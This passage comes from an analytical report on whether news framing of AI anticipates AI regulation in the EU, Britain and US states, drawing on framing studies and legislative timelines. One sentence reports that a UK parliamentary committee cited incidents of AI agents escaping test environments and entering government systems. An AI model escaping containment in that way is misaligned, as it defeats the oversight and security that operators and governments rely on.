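None of this measures the machine-superiority frame. "AI outperforms radiologists" matches none of the dictionaries. "AI is faster than radiologists" counts as innovation, "AI is displacing radiologists" as ethics, and "AI pulls ahead of radiologists" as competition between countries. A large shift in framing from human superiority to machine superiority could leave all three of Schiff's series unchanged.

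### How stable are the results?

Schiff had chosen the best-fitting model for each pair of sources, so he also ran all the regressions with one common model. The results barely changed. The figure for the *Times* and Congress, for instance, went from 13.1 to 13.5 percent (p = 0.019).

He then checked whether individual members of Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks with more public tweets. Across all 639 members, a one-standard-deviation rise in public tweets went with 1.10 extra tweets a week, reasonably close to the original 1.49. But he reports 6.23 extra tweets for the 306 members who used Twitter most and 5.45 for the 42 who tweeted about AI most. Since the 306 are among the 639, the other members would have had to post about five fewer AI tweets that week, which is hardly possible when all of Congress averaged fewer than seven. At least one of these estimates is probably wrong or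 on a different scale. All three are positive, but they are a poor guide to the size of the relationship. None of these checks used *Times* coverage.

The weekly averages have a similar problem. The 1,477 tweets from Congress work out to about 9.4 a week, but Schiff calculates his percentages from an average of 6.66. With the higher average, the 0.87 extra tweets would be a 9 percent increase instead of 13 percent. His total for the *Times* implies 37 articles a week, but his average is 18.56. He does not explain why the totals and averages differ.

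Schiff acknowledges that his choice of frames was partly subjective, that Congress posted few tweets about AI, and that three years under one presidential administration may not represent later periods. He did not account for elections or hold back any weeks of data to test the models' forecasts.

### Who led the debate in Sweden?

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, concluded that academics, rather than politicians, were leading the Swedish debate on AI around the time of ChatGPT's launch, in the sense that academics wrote more of the opinion pieces in major newspapers. They did not compare the newspapers with speeches or other parliamentary records, so the study gives no estimate of how far debate in the press led debate in parliament, or the reverse.

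They searched for opinion pieces from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 that mentioned AI, of which 74 were about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15, politicians 14, and people from non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and company staff co-wrote the other four. Three coders divided the texts among themselves and decided whether each text's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk.

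Of the 31 pieces by academics, 22 were about risk. Only three of the 14 pieces by politicians were about risk, all of them about short-term risks. The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, especially those on short-term risks.

Academics may have raised these risks before politicians took them up, but the data can't show it, because a minister who is worried about AI can propose a rule without writing to a newspaper, and editors decide which pieces to print. Fourteen pieces by politicians over more than two decades are also too few for a time series. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Sören Holmberg, who found that Swedish voters followed party representatives on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s, rather than leading them.

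The Swedish pieces also show how easily one writer or a coding choice can affect a count of frames in a small country. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. The coders filed under "ethics" some arguments that AI could never have a moral compass or become conscious, along with warnings about bias and threats to democracy. The arguments about morality and consciousness express the human-superiority frame, so anyone looking for a move away from that frame would have to recode the articles.

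### What happened in legislatures after ChatGPT?

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. Priorities differed, however. Members of the US Congress emphasised defence, for example, while those in Singapore linked AI to economic innovation and training workers.

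News coverage also surged after ChatGPT's launch, but journalists and politicians could both have been reacting to the product itself. Differences between countries make forecasting harder still, because the same news might lead to a defence bill in one country and a training programme in another.

Politicians can also talk about AI much more without changing how they describe it. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study of parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer. They found that the Parliament's narratives about AI stayed largely the same, even after ChatGPT's release. Throughout the period, the Parliament expressed confidence that governments could control AI and called for coordinated regulation.

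This is some evidence against a quick effect of press framing. Worry about AI increased in news coverage in the months after the launch, and if that had soon changed how legislators described AI, the change should have appeared in these documents. But the comparison is rough, because the news studies used different outlets and categories, and formal documents may change more slowly than speeches.

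*The AI Regulation Agenda in Traditional Mass Media*, by Trein, Maggetti and colleagues, provides part of what a better test would need. They classified 8,608 news articles on AI from France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, published between January 2020 and July 2025. Articles about innovation and growth tended to favour self-regulation, while articles about risk and ethics tended to favour stricter rules. A growing number tried to reconcile the two. Because each frame tends to go with a kind of regulation, a lasting shift from one to the other would suggest which kind of policy to expect.

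Trein and colleagues did not compare the articles with legislative debates, but their data overlap with Suter and colleagues' data for Switzerland and the United States from 2020 to 2024. A researcher could code both datasets for the same frames and test whether a frame's monthly share in the news predicts its share in later debates. The test should treat the months before and after ChatGPT's launch separately. Otherwise, the jump in late 2022 could make the two series look closely related even if they moved independently in every other month.

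## Did framing shift before the European and British AI rules?

The European Commission started work on the EU's AI Act years before ChatGPT, so the change in news coverage after the chatbot's launch cannot have prompted the law. It could still have influenced the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations. Britain is a better candidate for a framing effect, because talk of AI as a threat to humanity spread there just before the government changed course in 2023. That change led to a summit and a research institute but no law.

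The table compares the date of each possible shift with the dates of the first formal step and of adoption. None of these shifts is a measured rise in the machine-superiority frame, and only the increase in warnings comes from counting news articles.

| Policy | Possible shift | First formal step | Adoption | Shift compared with first step | Shift compared with adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
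| AI Act as proposed | More warnings in AI news, around the start of 2023 | White paper, February 2020 | May 2024 | Lagging | Leading |
| Rules for general-purpose models | The same | Council position, December 2022 | May 2024 | Simultaneous or lagging | Leading |
| British summit and safety institute | AI as a threat to humanity, March to May 2023 | Taskforce, April 2023 | No statute | Simultaneous | Not applicable |
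| Delay of the EU's high-risk duties | Regulation as an obstacle to competitiveness, by April 2025 | Proposal, November 2025 | June 2026 | Leading, but only in official documents | Leading |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Reports of abuse, January 2026 | Council amendment, March 2026 | June 2026 | Simultaneous | Leading |

### The AI Act before ChatGPT

Tolepbergen (2023), in *European Union Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, dates the start of the process to March 2018, when the Commission set up an expert group on AI. The group's job was to gather expertise and prepare ethics guidelines, so it was not yet aimed at a particular law. The Commission's February 2020 white paper, which set out options for legislation, is a better first formal step. The Commission then proposed the law in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

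An earlier framing shift might have prompted this work, but no study has found a suitable one. Stories about AI outperforming or replacing doctors peaked in 2018, the year the Commission appointed its experts, but yearly data cannot show which came first. The newspapers were also British and American, and the increase did not clearly last.

*Narrative dynamics in European Commission AI policy* (af Malmborg, 2023) describes the different narratives that Commission officials used between the first communication on AI and the proposal. The expert group promoted "trustworthy AI" in its documents from 2019 and 2020. That phrase is about whether people can rely on a system, and someone could use it whether they think the system is better or worse than a person.

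### Did the press repeat the Commission's language?

Tolepbergen's master's thesis compares 18 Commission texts with 53 articles from the *Financial Times*, *Politico*, *The Economist* and Reuters. He chose these outlets because EU decision-makers had named them in polls as the most influential. He coded each text for Entman's four elements (problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy), then used cluster analysis to group texts with similar combinations. He found three frames in the Commission texts and four in the press articles.

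The next table adds up the texts in every frame that contains a given element.

| Element of the frame | Commission | Press |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | 100% | 11% |
| Risks or negative consequences | 56% | 100% |
| Big technology companies as a cause | 0% | 30% |
| International competition as a cause | 28% | 19% |
| Investment as part of the remedy | 72% | 11% |
| Regulation as clearly desirable | 100% | 42% or 51% |

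The last figure is uncertain because the thesis gives the shares of two press frames in a table but swaps them in the text. Either way, about half of the articles warned the Commission against rushing into badly planned rules.

Journalists wrote more about harm than the Commission did. They also blamed companies such as Google and Amazon, which the Commission did in none of its frames, so they were evidently not copying it. Tolepbergen had expected the Commission to stress risks to justify regulation and the press to be fascinated by benefits, but he found the opposite in both cases.

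This is some evidence that AI coverage does not merely follow officials, but it does not show that officials followed the press. Tolepbergen looked at whether the Commission influenced the newspapers, not the reverse, and he pooled about five years of texts, so the order in which arguments appeared is lost. He was the only coder, although he coded everything twice. The stated period ends in 2022, yet the thesis cites several 2023 Reuters articles that discuss ChatGPT, so some of the worry in the press sample may date from after ChatGPT's launch.

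The language may also have come from the technology industry rather than from newspapers or officials. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) trace the EU's 2019–2025 vision of AI to the industry's belief that technology can solve social problems. If they are right, companies supplied some of the ideas directly, and a researcher who compared only newspapers and officials would miss the source.

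### Where did the general-purpose rules come from?

The Commission's proposal based the rules for an AI system on its use. Software for screening job applicants would face strict rules, for example, and a spam filter almost none. A model like the one behind ChatGPT is hard to classify this way because people can use it for both purposes and many others.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) attributes the extra categories to a "ChatGPT frenzy" that affected both the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament. This doesn't explain the Council's position, because the Council adopted it, including provisions on general-purpose AI, on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT launched. Governments had already been negotiating the text for months.

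The explanation is more plausible for the Parliament, which added a separate category for "foundation models" in June 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators that year. Warnings about AI had become much more common in the news by June, so in this case the framing shift came before the Parliament added the category.

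But members of the Parliament, their staff and their constituents could all try ChatGPT themselves without reading about it in the news. Its launch is an obvious common cause of the coverage and the amendments, and no researcher has separated the launch's effect on the amendments from the effect of the coverage. Researchers could try by checking whether members who cited news stories pushed for different rules from those who cited their own experience or expert advice.

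The most dramatic frame, extinction, arrived later. Carnegie Endowment's *Generative AI poses challenges for Europe* (2023) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted a statement on "the risk of extinction from AI" by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. She was speaking in September 2023, three months after the Parliament had settled its position, so her speech could have affected only the final negotiations. Those ended in a political deal on 8 December (*Securing the Future of GenAI*, 2024).

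According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, Parliament approved the law in March 2024 and the Council endorsed it in May. A framing index that jumped in early 2023 would have preceded adoption by more than a year, but forecasters would have gained little from it because the bill had been public since April 2021. Coverage could have helped them predict only what the law would contain, or perhaps how quickly the institutions would agree.

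### Did EU institutions change how they described AI?

*Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) studied risk language in EU policy documents and media articles around two events, the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. It combined a close reading of the texts with guided BERTopic, a topic model that researchers steer by supplying words for the subjects they expect. The prominent risks concerned cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and large-scale harms.

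None of these is a claim that machines are better than people. Two of them, computing power and education, lead more naturally to public spending than to prohibitions. The comparison also can't show who influenced whom, because officials and journalists could both have been reacting to the same two events. To find out, a researcher would have to date the rise of each risk in the documents and, separately, in the news.

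The evidence that official language changes after a law is clearer. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) reports that after the AI Act, EU documents moved from ethical aspirations to enforcement, with more about documentation and risk assessment. Attention to the future of work declined. Comparisons between machines and people are perhaps most common in discussions of work, so EU officials may have been writing less about AI replacing people just as it was becoming more capable.

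Goldmann and Plümer found that the Parliament's own narratives hardly changed between 2020 and 2024. According to CAIS, these narratives featured heroes and beneficiaries, and covered specific subjects such as security, surveillance and the global competition over AI. Goldmann's related conference paper, *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, explains the method in more detail. The hand-coding covered about 1,400 narratives from 18 European Parliament documents and 25 German Bundestag documents.

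The most common stories in both parliaments were "stories of control", in which a problem exists but policy can manage it. The second most common were stories of improvement in the European Parliament and stories of decline in the Bundestag. These preliminary findings suggest that two legislatures can receive much the same news about AI and describe it differently.

These narratives stayed stable, which counts against the claim that media framing moves lawmakers by changing their beliefs. That stability is less of a problem for Wolfe and colleagues' view that coverage mainly affects attention, because Suter and colleagues found that parliamentary talk surged, including in the European Parliament, where members emphasised ethical governance.

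The Parliament also added the foundation-model category in the middle of this stable period. A researcher who waited for legislators to change their framing would have missed one of the largest changes to the bill. Legislators' belief that they could control the technology may even have made it easier to add rules, because it gave them a ready response when a new version appeared.

The result rests on eighteen documents over five years, fewer than four a year, which is too few to reveal a shift that lasted only some months. It also depends on what the researcher counts. In *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani used computational tools to analyze EU documents from 2018 to 2025 and found that terms such as "Green AI" and "Safe AI" kept appearing and disappearing. Vocabulary can change quickly while the underlying narrative stays the same, so an index built on fashionable terms would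 register many shifts that mean little for policy.

### Britain in 2023

Sarah Cheung of the University of Edinburgh makes the most direct argument that a frame changed a government's approach to AI. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) examines how the release of well-known AI models in late 2022 and early 2023 set off widespread concern about "existential threats" to humanity. She concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to a frame that presented AI as a threat to the interests of all humanity.

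The dates fit her account fairly well.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a pause |
| 29 March | The government publishes a "pro-innovation" white paper that relies on existing regulators |
| 24 April | The government announces a £100 million taskforce on foundation models |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
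| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| 7 June | The government announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

In March, the government mainly wanted to avoid holding back innovation. About ten weeks later, in June, it was inviting other countries to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. The talk of catastrophe came between the two. Unlike the machine-superiority frame alone, the existential frame also included a culprit of sorts (unsafe development) and a remedy (slowing down, or at least testing the models).

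It is much harder to show that the press carried the frame to the government. Cheung's study of ideas in policymaking has no weekly count of the frame in British newspapers to compare with these dates. Sunak also heard from the companies in person, six days before the extinction statement. The chronology would look the same whether the frame reached him through a meeting or through the newspapers.

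Other governments were acting too. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024) discusses the summit, the G7's Hiroshima process and reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI. The technology's arrival could have prompted all of them, regardless of what British newspapers were writing.

The same technology also led to different policies in different places. In *Between Regulation and Promotion*, Busch compares Britain with Germany and argues that policymakers, who felt under enormous time pressure, relied mostly on their experience with earlier regulation and on the opportunities their political systems gave them. Framing may have mattered through that pressure, since talk of extinction could have persuaded ministers to act quickly, while experience and institutions determined what they did.

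No general AI statute followed. The summit and the institute needed money, invitations and a prime minister's interest, which Sunak could supply without a parliamentary majority for a bill. Chatham House, a London policy institute, lists four factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance: how the incident is framed, who holds authority and whether people accept it, whether there are established channels for coordination, and whether the main actors' incentives line up. In 2023 the EU already had a channel for legislation, a bill halfway through its institutions, and Britain had none. That difference explains the two outcomes at least as well as any difference in how their newspapers framed AI.

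The frame appeared too late to give much warning. The extinction statement came eight days before the government announced the summit, far too little time to establish that the shift would last. Even the March letter came only about a month before the taskforce.

### Has Britain passed an AI law since?

Three years later, Britain still has no general AI law. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government wanted to lead on regulation but could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

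The British government took a narrower step that same month, when it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they are based.

Parliament is pressing for more regulation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the present arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, of mandatory incident reporting, and of a power to stop a dangerous system. The committee based its concern partly on recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered government systems. A forecaster could have followed these incidents without measuring how journalists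 framed them.

Ministers have nevertheless postponed a dedicated AI law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), they first want to agree common safeguards with other countries, using Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, called an AI law "not something any one country could pass". The interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and the intelligence service MI6. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that Reynolds is concerned such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models.

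Reynolds's argument implies that the more capable the newest models are, the more a country stands to lose if their makers stay away. So a rise in a British index of the machine-superiority frame throughout the autumn of 2026 would have been equally consistent with a new law and with the decision not to have one.

### The Digital Omnibus and the delay

The EU has since both weakened and strengthened its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and banned AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The first group of high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 and others in 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

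Official language changed before the delay. In *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025) counted 62 mentions of innovation in the Commission's 25-page AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. The plan mentioned fundamental rights only in connection with the AI Act, which it said the EU should simplify.

The count alone is weak evidence of a shift, because the Commission had been promoting investment and competitiveness since 2018. The role of regulation, however, had changed. All three frames that Tolepbergen found for the earlier period presented rules as desirable and as a way to help Europe benefit from AI. Helberger and colleagues read the plan as showing that, by 2025, the Commission saw rules as an obstacle. On 19 November 2025, seven months after the plan, the Commission formally proposed delaying the duties.

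It is unknown whether the press led this change. The argument that strict rules would stifle innovation appeared in Tolepbergen's newspaper articles as early as 2020, but an argument already in circulation five years before a decision is a weak signal of it. Testing this would require the monthly share of coverage that used the argument. Trein and colleagues' articles from France and Germany, which run to July 2025, could supply part of that data. So could the archive behind JRC (2025), a report by the Commission's research service. The archive holds 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI, collected from European online media between January 2022 and July 2025.

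Helberger and colleagues point to other possible explanations for the delay, including heavy pressure from the Trump administration and large technology companies, and a French and German push for rules friendlier to business. Public opinion is an unlikely cause, since their survey in six countries found that citizens did not favour deregulation. Politicians might still have believed that voters wanted it, but Helberger and colleagues note that citizens were largely absent from the debate.

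The timetable also mattered. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the law's aims as reducing the regulatory burden and responding to acknowledged problems with implementation. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, whether or not companies and regulators were ready. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the EU published the amendments on 24 July, nine days before that deadline. A forecaster who knew the deadline and which preparations were unfinished would have had good reason to expect a postponement.

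They could also have read the action plan, which already called for simplification. The plan was arguably the first formal step, in which case the language and the policy changed at the same time. Either way, the useful warning was in a 25-page official document, and finding it didn't require coding thousands of news articles.

### Abuse reports and the nudification ban

The Commission's proposal was about simplification, but the ban followed changes in January 2026 to Grok, the AI tool of the social media company X, that let people generate sexual images of others. RTÉ's *MEPs back proposed ban on 'nudification' apps* describes the reaction as global outrage. France, Germany and Britain opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

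The Council added a ban to its negotiating position on 10 March. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that France and Spain had championed the measure, and that Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole file without it. The article attributes the political impetus to a gap in the law, which the Commission confirmed in a letter to a member of the Parliament on 11 March. The Council had acted a day earlier, so the letter can at most have helped the ban pass the Parliament.

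Members of the European Parliament seem to have had the public in mind. In the Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Michael McNamara, one of the two lead negotiators, calls the ban "something that our citizens expect". Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) reports that the Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

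The outrage came about two months before the Council's amendment, though the two appear simultaneous in quarterly data. Adoption followed within six months of the outrage, which is unusually quick for an EU law. Among the European and British rules, this is the clearest case of news about harm preceding a legal change.

This case is weaker evidence for framing as a leading indicator. The scandal was a focusing event that brought a surge of coverage, so counting articles would probably have given the same signal as measuring frames. No study has tested whether journalists changed how they described such images or just wrote about them more.

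Still, the reports had identifiable victims, a tool that caused the harm, a company responsible for it and an obvious remedy, all of which the machine-superiority frame lacks. They also appeared while the Omnibus, a bill to amend the AI Act, was already moving through the institutions, so supporters of a ban could attach it to a law that governments wanted to pass before August. If the scandal had broken in the autumn, after the Omnibus had become law, the Commission would have had to draft a new proposal, and the same coverage might have preceded a ban by years.

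## What came before the AI laws of the United States?

US officials were writing about the ethics of AI years before ChatGPT, but they proposed few measures to address it. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) studied 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had selected as its key AI texts. They total about 2,300 pages and include strategies, technical reports and requests for information. Schiff coded them by hand for innovation, ethics and geopolitics, roughly the same three frames as in his study of tweets.

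| Frame | Documents that mention it | Documents in which it is the most common |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Innovation was the leading frame in more than three times as many documents as ethics, although almost as many documents mentioned ethics as mentioned innovation. Counting mentions alone would therefore overstate the importance of ethics relative to innovation.

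### How ethics dropped out of federal policy

Officials tended to raise ethics in introductions and mission statements, and much less when they discussed what the government should do. They also often treated ethics as a way to speed up adoption, reasoning that people who trust AI will adopt it sooner. Four familiar proposals made up 53 percent of the solutions Schiff coded: cooperation with industry, research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers. Fairness and bias came up in 41 documents, but often as one item in a long list of problems.

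Schiff suggests some reasons, two of which come from Kingdon's account of how proposals survive. Engineers can offer technical fixes for privacy, but reducing inequality would take reforms that many US policymakers don't accept. Agencies also interpret broad goals in terms of the work they already do. The road safety agency knows how to write rules for self-driving cars but has no obvious way to address inequality.

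He also recorded 274 mentions of focusing events, nearly 96 percent of which concerned developments such as technical advances, military rivalry and adoption by industry. Wrongful arrests, self-driving car crashes and the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. Stories of machines beating people would probably fall under two of his categories, "games" and "technical performance", so they may have reached federal officials more easily than scandals did. However, the usual response in these documents was more research and training, not regulation.

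During part of the same period, the ethics frame was spreading in *The New York Times* and in tweets from Congress. A forecast of federal ethics rules based on that coverage would have been wrong, at least up to 2020. The study can't show whether the press influenced the documents, because Schiff pooled five years of texts, nearly all from the executive branch, and was the only coder.

### The 2023 executive order and its revocation

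The federal government eventually placed duties on AI developers through an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Jones Day's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2023) explains that developers of models that posed risks to national security, the economy or public health had to notify the government when training them and share safety test results.

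This order fits the idea of a leading frame better than any other American measure. Warnings became more common in AI news between December 2022 and May 2023, and the White House said in July 2023 that it was drafting an order. Under the dating rule, the shift came before both the first formal step and adoption. The lead was of little practical use, though, because a forecaster could not have calculated the average for the six months after ChatGPT's launch until June, about a month before the White House made its plans public. ChatGPT could have prompted both the warnings and the order.

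President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican Party had promised to do this before the election, calling the order "dangerous", according to Tech.co's *Trump Reverses Biden's AI Safety Law* (2025). The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) describes the move as expected and says it had been "previewed for several months". Three days later, Trump told his advisers to look for actions taken under the order that conflicted with his own policy, as Hunton's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) reports.

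Nobody has dated a framing shift that could account for the revocation, which came less than 15 months after the order was issued. A forecaster could have predicted it from the party's promise and the election result alone.

### One veto and three state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed another exactly a year later. The state Senate had passed SB 1047 in May 2024. The bill would have required developers of powerful models to take "reasonable care" to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

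Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted rules based on evidence. IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes* quotes his objection that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He also pointed out in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in the state. In Entman's terms, Newsom accepted much of the problem definition but rejected the remedy, which a forecaster could not have predicted from an index of catastrophe coverage.

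When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop "workable guardrails", as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports. The group published its recommendations in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the vetoed bill, drew on them for SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

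Both bills had the same sponsor and came before the same governor, and no study has found that press framing changed between them. The proposal, however, had changed a good deal. This looks like Kingdon's policy stream, in which specialists revise an idea until politicians can accept it.

New York's RAISE Act followed on 19 December 2025 (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026), with similar frameworks and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois then passed SB 315, which adds yearly audits by outside firms from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the governor signed it that month. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones. A forecaster following the company's lobbying would have noticed that change without reading any news coverage.

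The table compares the early-2023 rise in warnings with each measure. The last column gives a range because nobody knows which month the shift began.

| Measure | First formal step | What happened | Months from the shift to the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal executive order | White House announcement, July 2023 | Signed October 2023 | 2–7 |
| SB 1047, California | Bill, February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | 9–14 |
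| Colorado's AI Act | Bill, April 2024 | Signed May 2024, scaled back 2026 | 11–16 |
| Revocation of the federal order | New order, January 2025 | Effective the same day | 20–25 |
| SB 53, California | Bill, January 2025 | Signed September 2025 | 20–25 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Bill, March 2025 | Signed December 2025, narrowed March 2026 | 22–27 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Bill, 2026 session | Signed July 2026 | Over 30 |

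By the dating rule, the shift leads in every row, including the veto and the revocation. This is a weakness of the rule, which sets no limit on how long a lead can be, so everything that follows a shift counts in its favour. With a 12-month limit, only the executive order would clearly qualify. Whether SB 1047 and the Colorado law qualified would depend on when in the range the shift began. That would leave at most three measures: an order that a new president revoked, a bill that a governor vetoed and a law that legislators later cut back.

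Three of the five measures in the table that imposed new duties have since been weakened or undone. The Colorado law dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes a "near total collapse" of such broad protections this year. New York's amendments of 27 March limited the RAISE Act's main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue (AI Law Wiki, *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026*, 2026). Maine's governor also vetoed a moratorium on data centres.

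Attempts to weaken state laws can fail too. In 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws proposed by a group of Republican senators. That December, Trump ordered a task force to challenge state laws in court. A forecast of "less regulation" in 2025 would have been right about the Biden order but wrong about the moratorium, California and New York.

### How often do AI bills become law?

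Estimates of the share of state AI bills that became law in 2025 range from about one in twenty to one in five. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, used a Vanderbilt University database in which 219 of 1,065 active state bills had become law by 11 August. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, a study for the Brookings Institution, counted 22 of 260 bills as passed into law by 27 June. Two other widely used counts are in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, and *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), by the Future of Privacy Forum.

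| Count for 2025 | Bills | Laws | Share | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, to August | 1,065 | 219 | 21% | Everything about AI |
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 144 | 12% | "AI-related", broadly defined |
| IAPP, to July | 56 | 6 | 11% | General rules for private companies |
| Brookings, to June | 260 | 22 | 8% | Brookings's own selection |
| Future of Privacy Forum, to October | 210 | 11 | 5% | Bills likely to affect companies |

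The date of the count explains some of the gap, because many bills were still waiting for a vote or a signature in late June. The Future of Privacy Forum's figure would rise to nearly 10 percent if governors signed the nine more bills then on their desks. By 20 October, Brookings's tracker had grown to 386 bills. It listed 44 laws on government use and oversight of AI alone, twice the number of laws it had listed on all subjects in June.

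A database's scope matters at least as much. MultiState found more bills than Vanderbilt but far fewer laws, so the two lists must contain different kinds of bill. A database that includes everything probably picks up some budgets and other routine bills that mention AI in passing and are likely to become law anyway. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) removed about 89 budget bills from their sample for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*. They also dropped bills such as an Arizona bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once.

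Many of the rest don't regulate anything, and a framing index that predicts the creation of a study group has predicted very little. About 30 percent of the 1,804 state and federal bills that Pham and colleagues kept were mainly about setting up task forces. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) classified 3,124 state AI bills and found that one in four was purely procedural, creating a study or a committee but no substantive policy.

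The share of bills that pass also varies by subject and state. In the October data, 38.6 percent of bills on responsible governance had passed, compared with 15.5 percent of those on transparency and trust. In June, none of the 53 bills on sexual images had become law, while six of the 13 on employment had. The American Enterprise Institute's *More than 1,000 AI Bills Later* reports that Texas enacted more than a quarter of its 41 bills in the five most common areas, while New York considered 76 and passed relatively few. So an increase in bills in New York is weaker evidence that laws will follow than the same increase in Texas.

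For 2026, there are good counts of laws but no comparable success rate yet. Brennen, who runs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. If states enacted as many AI laws in the second half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025 (38), the total would be 147. Engine, which represents startups, puts the number of bills at more than 1,500. Dividing Brennen's count by Engine's would not give a meaningful success rate, because their definitions differ and several legislatures were still sitting.

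Brennen also found that only 29 states had enacted an AI law by July 2026, down from 39 a year earlier, and suggests that federal pressure may be one reason. Another is the legislative calendar. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and Winters and Weiland name all of these except Nevada among the leaders in AI laws in 2025. Up to four of the ten states that account for the drop may not have been in session, so part of the drop is not evidence of less political appetite for AI laws.

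### What predicts AI laws apart from the news?

Media framing is useful to a forecaster only if it improves on predictors that are easy to look up, such as which party governs a state. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 such predictors on state laws up to 2022. In that period, legislators introduced 181 AI bills and enacted 27 (15 percent).

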